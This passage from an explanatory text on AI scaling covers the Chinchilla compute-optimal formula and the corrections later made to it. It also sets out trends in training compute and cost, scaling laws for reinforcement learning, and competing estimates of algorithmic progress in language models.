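E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

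The best split for a given budget follows from the formula. Since C ≈ 6ND, the amount of data must be C/(6N), and the loss depends only on N:

**L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β**

As N grows, the A term falls and the B term rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

**αA/N^α = βB/D^β**

The left side measures how much the loss would fall if the model were slightly larger in percentage terms, and the right side does the same for the data. At the optimum, an extra 1% of either is worth the same. Combining this condition with C ≈ 6ND gives

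**N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))**

The exponent for N was 0.46, a little below the other two estimates. All three imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant, at about 20.

Gopher's training budget was about 5.76×10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and C = 120N², so the same budget would train a model with N = √(5.76×10²³/120), or about 69 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter as many tokens.

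Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows what the formula, with its published constants, predicts for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
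| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher's loss from finite data is almost five times its loss from finite model size, so it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's loss from finite model size is 0.03 higher than Gopher's, but its loss from finite data is 0.09 lower.

Chinchilla's total loss is only slightly lower than Gopher's, but it does clearly better on benchmarks. Gopher's loss of 1.99 means that it gives the correct next token a typical probability of 13.7%, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 raises that to 14.4%. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, it averaged 65.1%, against 54.4% for Gopher. Chinchilla also costs less to run, since it has a quarter of the parameters.

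The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of allocation, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different mix of text and a modified way of cutting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list these changes and say the optimizer helped. In a smaller test that isolates allocation better, they trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one with 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and one with 4.7 billion, close to Kaplan's. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

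The forecast is most impressive for how far it extrapolated, from fixed-budget experiments of at most 3×10²¹ FLOP to Chinchilla, which used nearly 200 times as much compute. A developer about to spend millions on one run can choose the model's size from experiments that cost a small fraction as much. But this was a single success, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. They also noticed that the trend in the best model size bends slightly downwards at high compute, so even the sizes they recommended may be too large.

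*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers often train small models on much more text than the rule suggests because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Kaplan's exponent for model size was 0.73 and Hoffmann's was about 0.50, a gap that matters more as compute budgets grow. If compute rises 1,000-fold, the optimal model size grows about 155-fold under Kaplan's law and 32-fold under Hoffmann's. Because two careful groups differed this much, developers had reason to question how far to trust either law.

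Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much.

That explained a small part of the discrepancy. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's experiment and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on one of two datasets, and the results on the other were similar.

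| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

The right comparison for the starting value of 0.84 is 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues got from their runs before adjusting for batch size and arriving at 0.73.

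The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for little of the arithmetic in a large model but can account for most of it in a very small one. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their counts of parameters and compute. Suppose the best model size doubles when compute quadruples, an exponent of 0.5. If the counts miss half of the small model's parameters and compute but none of the large model's, model size appears to grow 4-fold and compute 8-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.67.

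Warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan and colleagues set it at about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models with small compute budgets should have finished training by then, so they needed extra text to get through the warmup. This made the best amount of text look too high at small budgets and made it appear to grow too slowly as budgets increased. The batch size, the amount of text processed between weight updates, was also too large for small models, so their weights were updated only a few hundred times in a whole run.

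Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, gave a simpler explanation, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary, out of their count. According to Pearce and Song's fit, these make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct and simulated training runs for models of Kaplan's sizes, counting parameters as Kaplan did. The simulated exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

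The two papers disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting. The simulation assumes that Hoffmann's formula holds for models with under a thousand parameters, far smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so Porian's step-by-step experiments are better evidence on the causes. The papers agree that the right exponent is about 0.5 and that the learning-rate schedule hardly affects it. They also agree that the error came from very small models, where details that are negligible at full size distort the trend. The same problem can affect any forecast of a large run from small ones.

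### What the refit corrected

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants in Hoffmann's formula imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two estimates and the ratio used for Chinchilla itself were about 20. The table above shows signs of this discrepancy. By the formula, an extra 1% of data would have helped Chinchilla about 1.6 times as much as an extra 1% of parameters, so the model was still too large for its compute budget.

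Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. Then they fitted the formula again:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

They traced the difference to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the result was so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the loss from finite data by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

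The early stop also explains some implausibly narrow error bars. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02.

With the refitted constants, the best model for 5.76×10²³ FLOP has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the real Chinchilla. The correction therefore strengthens the evidence for the 20-to-1 rule and brings the three estimates into agreement. The refitted formula also predicts a smaller improvement, with a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, roughly half the gap predicted by the original fit. The individual constants remain uncertain, and the standard error of B is more than half of B.

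### Diminishing returns

The formula also shows how a larger compute budget reduces loss. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the losses from finite size and finite data both shrink in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β). With the published exponents, γ is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154.

The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss because more compute can remove it. Halving it requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/γ), which is about 90 with the published exponents. Halving it twice requires more than 8,000 times the compute. With the refitted exponents, γ is 0.178 and each halving takes about 49 times the compute. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss with the published exponents and 34% with the refitted ones.

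Kaplan and colleagues' law appears to predict even smaller gains from compute, because its exponent for the whole loss is only 0.05. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. But their formula has no E, so it implies that compute could eventually remove even the loss due to the unpredictability of text. Pearce and Song show that this omission, together with the parameter counting and the small models, accounts for most of the difference between the two laws.

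Both sides of the argument over compute can use these numbers. Critics can point out that each equal reduction in loss takes many times more compute than the last. Supporters can reply that loss keeps falling as predicted, and that a small drop may bring a large gain in capability, as it did with Chinchilla. Loss alone can't settle the argument, because buyers care about what a model can do. Whether a 90-fold increase in compute is worthwhile depends on how fast compute gets cheaper and how much developers can spend.

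### How training compute has grown, and what it costs

Developers have so far been willing to pay for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4 to 6), which adds up to a factor of about 10,000. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 900 times Chinchilla's budget. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute could train a model of about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, if a developer could find that much good text.

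Measured in logs, about three quarters of this growth in compute came from larger budgets and the rest from better chip performance per dollar. Training cost rose 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rose 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, which is close to the yearly growth in compute, although the chip figure covers a shorter period.

Sutton's argument rests on compute getting cheaper, but training compute has grown mostly through larger budgets. If budgets had stayed flat and only chips had improved, training compute would have grown by about half each year, and halving the reducible loss would have taken more than 11 years with the published exponents. At 5-fold annual growth, it takes about 2.8 years, but the price of a frontier run rises about 34-fold in that time. For a run that stays the same size, cheaper chips cut the cost by a third each year, though this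 gain is uneven. Chip performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

This pace may not last. Developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

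Growth in the supply of AI chips is slowing too. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If compute per training run grows 5-fold a year and the length of runs grows 1.4-fold, the computing capacity used for each run must grow about 3.6-fold. Frontier developers can outpace the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI points out that most AI compute is still held outside the top developers. Once they hold a much larger share, their capacity can grow only about as fast as total chip production, unless the industry raises capital spending well above its current level, which is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

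Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes the cost of running models for customers, so only part of it paid for training.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that do not reason at length. The extra 8 points a year are hard to attribute to larger training runs alone. More compute may still explain part of the gain, because reasoning models use more of it when they answer and developers use more of it in a later stage of training. But the Chinchilla formula does not apply to that later stage.

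### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The natural measure of performance is the pass rate, the share of tasks the model gets right. Unlike the loss, the pass rate can't improve forever.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes an S-shaped curve for the pass rate R as compute C grows:

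**R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)**

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling the method approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between R₀ and R_max, and k sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 70%, and k is 1. It reaches 50% at C_mid, 66% with ten times that compute, and just under 70% with a hundred times.

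The paper reports that curves fitted to early training closely matched the final results. Similar evidence made scaling laws useful for ordinary training. It also reports that a method that outperforms another at a small compute budget can do worse than it at a large one. This agrees with Sutton but makes the choice of method more important. If performance follows an S-curve as compute grows, more compute brings a model closer to its method's ceiling without raising that ceiling.

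Other researchers use a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the pass rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this rule with the S-curve and finds that both fit its training runs almost perfectly. Their predictions differ at much larger budgets because the simpler rule has no ceiling. But the S-curve usually flattens only late in training, at budgets most researchers can't afford, so they can't distinguish the two with ordinary experiments.

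In the same paper, forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, while forecasts for coding and planning were noisier. The Chinchilla forecast extended to nearly 200 times the compute used to fit it. The case for compute is therefore much less secure for reinforcement learning than for training on text, at least in published work. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size follows a power law in compute, but for reinforcement learning in general, not for language models.

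### How much of the difference between models compute explains

Scaling laws come from experiments in which one team changes the compute budget and keeps everything else the same. Real models also differ in their data, methods and developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these influences for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

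They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adjusted for guessing, and fitted this equation:

**logit(score) = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder**

The period effect is the progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, meaning anything that lets one company consistently get more from the same compute, including better data and using larger models as teachers. The remainder is specific to one model. The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%.

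The equation also lets us express the other effects as equivalent increases in compute. The period effect between the earliest and latest models is 0.69, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from the major developers. In the full sample, the model-specific remainder accounts for 47%, more than compute does. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

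At the frontier, compute matters much more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best early model's performance to scale, and 88% of the best late model's. The changes in log-odds (the logit of the score) are easier to interpret than these shares. The table shows the change in the best model, from Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%), and in the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

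| Source of change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The roughly 5,000-fold growth in compute is more than enough to explain the best model's whole improvement. GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for a model of its size and maker. Mertens and colleagues infer that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate.

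That result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest run it knows of. If GPT-4.5 used 5×10²⁶ FLOP instead, the contribution of compute drops from 2.9 to about 2.2. When they excluded all models that needed such estimates, scale was still the largest source of progress at the frontier.

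The value of b is also uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models by compute, b was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. If 0.47 is right at the frontier, the 5,000-fold increase accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or two thirds. If the lower figure for GPT-4.5 is also right, it accounts for about half. Compute is therefore probably the largest single cause of progress at the frontier in this period, but its share of the improvement could be anywhere from half to all.

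The sample also leaves out reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute those models use when answering. Adding the ten excluded models reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though scale was still the largest factor.

For the smallest adequate model, compute's contribution is instead negative (−1.4), because the training compute needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold. Shared progress and the developers' own methods offset this in about equal parts. The fall is about 8,000-fold if small developers are included, but the 50-fold figure is safer because small developers competing on a public leaderboard have good reason to tune their models to the test. Both figures are for a low score, and Mertens and colleagues give no equivalent for the levels that recent models have reached. They suggest that these savings are also a root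 cause of falling inference prices, since a model that needs less training compute for the same score is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

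## The case for better algorithms

Advocates of better algorithms argue that AI would keep improving even if training budgets stopped growing, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the training compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell about 50-fold. This supports the argument, because bigger budgets cannot explain a fall in the compute required. The argument also bears more directly on price than the case for larger runs does, since spending more on training improves the best model but does not reduce the compute needed to match an older one.

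### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements are hard to compare when they are measured in different units. One method lowers the loss by 3%, while another adds four points to an exam score. Researchers put them on one scale using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the old method to match the improved one.

Suppose an old method scores 50% on a test with 100 units of compute, and each doubling of compute adds 5 points. A new method scores 60% with the same 100 units. The old method would need two doublings, or 400 units, to score 60%, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4. If the new method also gains 5 points per doubling, it can reach the old score of 50% with 25 units. A developer can therefore use the new method to train a better model with the same compute, or an equally good model with a quarter of the compute.

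Gains from separate improvements multiply if they do not overlap, so a 4x gain and a 2.5x gain together make a 10x gain. Researchers call the product of physical compute and the accumulated gain "effective compute".

All of this assumes that each doubling of compute improves both methods by the same amount. If the new method gained 6 points per doubling instead of 5, its advantage would grow with the size of the training run. The experiments in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that this happened with the transformer.

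### The first estimate, for image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, as a fixed standard. They retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient.

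EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown credit these savings to several inventions, including sparser connections, shortcuts that let a layer pass its input on unchanged, and automated searches for good network designs. They ran only a few tests to separate the effects of these inventions, so their list is largely informed opinion.

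The figure of 44 is also sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4.

Hernandez and Brown think that a factor of 44 understates total algorithmic progress, because it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Earlier methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match AlexNet. This omission matters for the history of AI, but much less for the price of a fixed capability, because a capability has no price until somebody has built it.

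Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found faster progress in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. They suggest that their method also captures improvements in the software that runs networks on chips, which Hernandez and Brown might have missed.

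### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Their analysis required each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text, and loss on one of three standard collections of text, and they had all of these for about 230 models. They then used at most three models from any paper, so that a few papers with many variants would not dominate the results.

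Their equation is the Chinchilla formula with time added:

**L = E + A/(N·e^(gY))^α + B/(D·e^(hY))^β**

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which each parameter and each token becomes more useful. If h is 0.7, a token is about as useful as two tokens were the year before, since e^0.7 is about 2. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

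The central estimates in the 2024 preprint are about 0.06 for g and about 0.90 for h. Their sum is 0.96, so the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2.6 a year. The median halving time from repeated fits is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues round this to about 8 months, or a factor of 2.8 a year.

Neither g nor h is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. Fits with a higher g have a lower h, and only the sum is reasonably stable. So the data cannot show whether developers got better at using parameters or at using text. They also cannot show whether a token became more useful because the algorithm learned more from it or because the text was better. The 2.8 therefore includes improvements in data quality, but excludes anything done to a model after its main training on text.

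The interval of roughly 5 to 14 months is probably too narrow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and in the paper they published at the NeurIPS conference, the central estimate is still about 8 months but the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months. That range is equivalent to a yearly improvement of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

The preprint's own results show that compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement in language models. Extended from 2014 to 2023, its trend implies that better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is 58% of the combined growth on a log scale. The preprint also calculates Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have come. These attribute 60% to 95% of the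 improvement to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms, depending on which two models are compared.

The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data shows a saving close to that size. In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute accounts for the larger share of the improvement in the best models. But a yearly saving of 2.8 times still makes an old level of performance much cheaper to reach, and it exceeds the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar.

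### Whitfill's objection

In Ho and colleagues' equation, all models from the same year are equally efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. The fit therefore mixes up the effect of using more compute and data with the effect of having better algorithms.

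The error can make algorithmic progress look slower or faster than it was. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some of the improvement that came from algorithms, and so understates progress. But a developer with much better algorithms may be able to lead the market with a modest amount of data, and so have little reason to use more. Large datasets are then used with weaker algorithms, which makes data look less useful than it is, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

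Whitfill offers one piece of evidence for the second case. Ho and colleagues' exponent for data, β, is about 0.04, while the refit of the Chinchilla experiments, which held the algorithm fixed, gives about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so using the experimental value makes the rate about nine times smaller. A halving every 8 months would become one every 6 years.

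Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data, most of which fall in a range where scaling laws with quite different exponents look alike. Their main version also leaves out E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. This shrinks the apparent effects of data and time by the same proportion, so their ratio, which is the rate of progress, would not change. They report similar exponents with E included, but they can hardly estimate E from their data.

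To see how much selection could affect the estimates, Whitfill simulated models using the dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

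Simpler comparisons suggest a halving time much shorter than six years. Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched three older ones, including GPT-2, and found that the compute needed had halved every 6 to 15 months. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an Epoch AI essay by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and does far better on MMLU. This implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Neither comparison relies on the disputed exponent. The essay nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", and the objection is a good reason to distrust the precision of the 2.8 figure.

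### What transformers and mixture-of-experts models change

Most language models before 2017 were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of the text so far. To process the thousandth token, the network needs the summary from the 999th, so the steps must happen in order and most of a modern chip sits idle. The summary also has a fixed size, so the network tends to lose details from early in a passage.

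A transformer lets each token look directly at the earlier ones. From every token i the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each a list of d numbers. The step known as attention then combines them:

**outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)**

The weights wᵢⱼ for each token add up to 1. A token whose query closely matches an earlier token's key takes most of its information from that token, however far back it is. During training the whole text is already known, so the chip can calculate the outputs for all thousand tokens at once, as a few large matrix multiplications. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text.

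These changes save money in different ways. Direct access to earlier text lowers the loss for a given number of operations, which is a compute-equivalent gain. Working in parallel doesn't change the number of operations, but it lets chips complete them much faster, so this part of the benefit does not show up in studies that count FLOP. Parallelism helps much less when the finished model writes, because the model still has to produce its answer one token at a time.

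The 2024 preprint estimates the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a log scale, that is about a fifth of the algorithmic progress it estimates over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. Hernandez and Brown found a much larger reduction in translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 61 times less compute. But compared with GNMT, a recurrent system only a year older than the transformer, the reduction was a factor of 9, which is close to the preprint's 7.2.

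The Chinchilla rule also counts as an algorithmic improvement, even though it came from research on scaling. By the preprint's calculation, dividing the compute budget as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend has the same effect as using 1.75 times the compute at the scale of GPT-2 and about 4 times at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, whereas an ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all of them. They replace some of the transformer's layers with many smaller parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores.

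Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion process every token and the rest form 30 experts of 3 billion each. If the router picks two experts per token, each token uses 16 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, that is 32 billion operations, compared with 200 billion for a dense model of the same size. Training compute falls too, because the N in C ≈ 6ND becomes the number of active parameters. The compute-equivalent gain is smaller than the sixfold cut in arithmetic, since the model usually performs somewhat worse than the dense one. The operator also still needs enough memory for all 100 billion parameters.

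In a 2025 analysis of the prices of open-weight models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues say the number of active parameters is the most important factor in the cost of running a model, because it determines how much arithmetic the chip must do and how much data it must fetch from memory. They estimated that inference got 3 to 10 times more efficient each year, after trying to exclude the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Part of the gain came from needing fewer active parameters for the same quality, and part from running each parameter more cheaply.

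In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured capability per parameter. They defined a model's density as the estimated number of parameters a model from a reference family would need to match its scores, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. They found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled roughly every three months, which is more than tenfold growth a year.

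This is much faster than the fall in training compute, but both rates can be right. A developer can halve a model's size and train it on four times as much text. By C ≈ 6ND, training then takes twice the compute, while generating each token takes half as much. Density is therefore a better guide to the cost of running a model than to the cost of training it.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

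Recent estimates for training compute are mostly higher than 2.8. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, much as Zhu did for prices. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then fitted

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

where b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k they looked only within families of Llama models, which Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes. This deals with part of Whitfill's objection, because differences in skill between developers cannot distort a comparison within one family.

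On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Matching a year's rise in b by adding compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. But the estimate of k comes from three families of four models each. Using the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4 a year, using the Llama 3.1 models gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was 9.

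These numbers suggest, as a rough estimate, that progress would continue on a fixed budget but more slowly. The best models gained 0.55 points of capability a year, and better algorithms and data would have supplied about 0.3 of that with no growth in compute. At 0.3 points a year, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years instead of two. The estimate of 0.3 is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Researchers also made these discoveries while their budgets for experiments were growing, so a real freeze would probably slow progress further.

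The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper distinguishes two meanings of "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve because of better algorithms, for a given growth in compute.

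Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier. Later developers know that the goal is possible, may know how the first developer reached it, and can use distillation. Catch-up is also easier to measure, since it needs only dates, scores and estimates of compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to estimate what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them.

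For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index. The median fall in training compute was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was 57-fold. The median is the safer figure because the average depends heavily on one score, 45, for which compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, based on models released within seven months of each other. Excluding that score and keeping the same weights gives an average of about 25-fold.

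Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. A new calculation without them still gave 16 and 44, and Shah withdrew the point. His other criticisms are harder to answer. Developers may tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and reasoning models move part of the cost from training to inference, which this method does not count. Shah still agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up. His forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a 13-fold fall for one recent score, while MIRI expected a 20-fold fall overall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

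| Estimate | What it follows | Times less training compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Networks that match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition in general, from 2012 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after the main training on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 (1 to 50) |
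| MIRI | The smallest run that reaches an old score, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) |

The difference between catch-up and frontier progress explains part of this spread. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate excludes distilled models, while MIRI's includes them, and distillation is among the cheapest ways to reach an old score. Epoch AI's essay reports that the 2025 study's central estimate rose from 6 to 10 when an alternative method tracked the compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability. The 2024 study's estimate is lower than both the 2025 study's and MIRI's, partly because it covers only the main training on text and omits later stages such as reinforcement learning. The ranges overlap so much that chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

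*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree much more closely: the 8-month halving, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's figure of about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3 times a year. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, since Amodei's figure is a guess and Gundlach and colleagues' figure comes from the price of running models.

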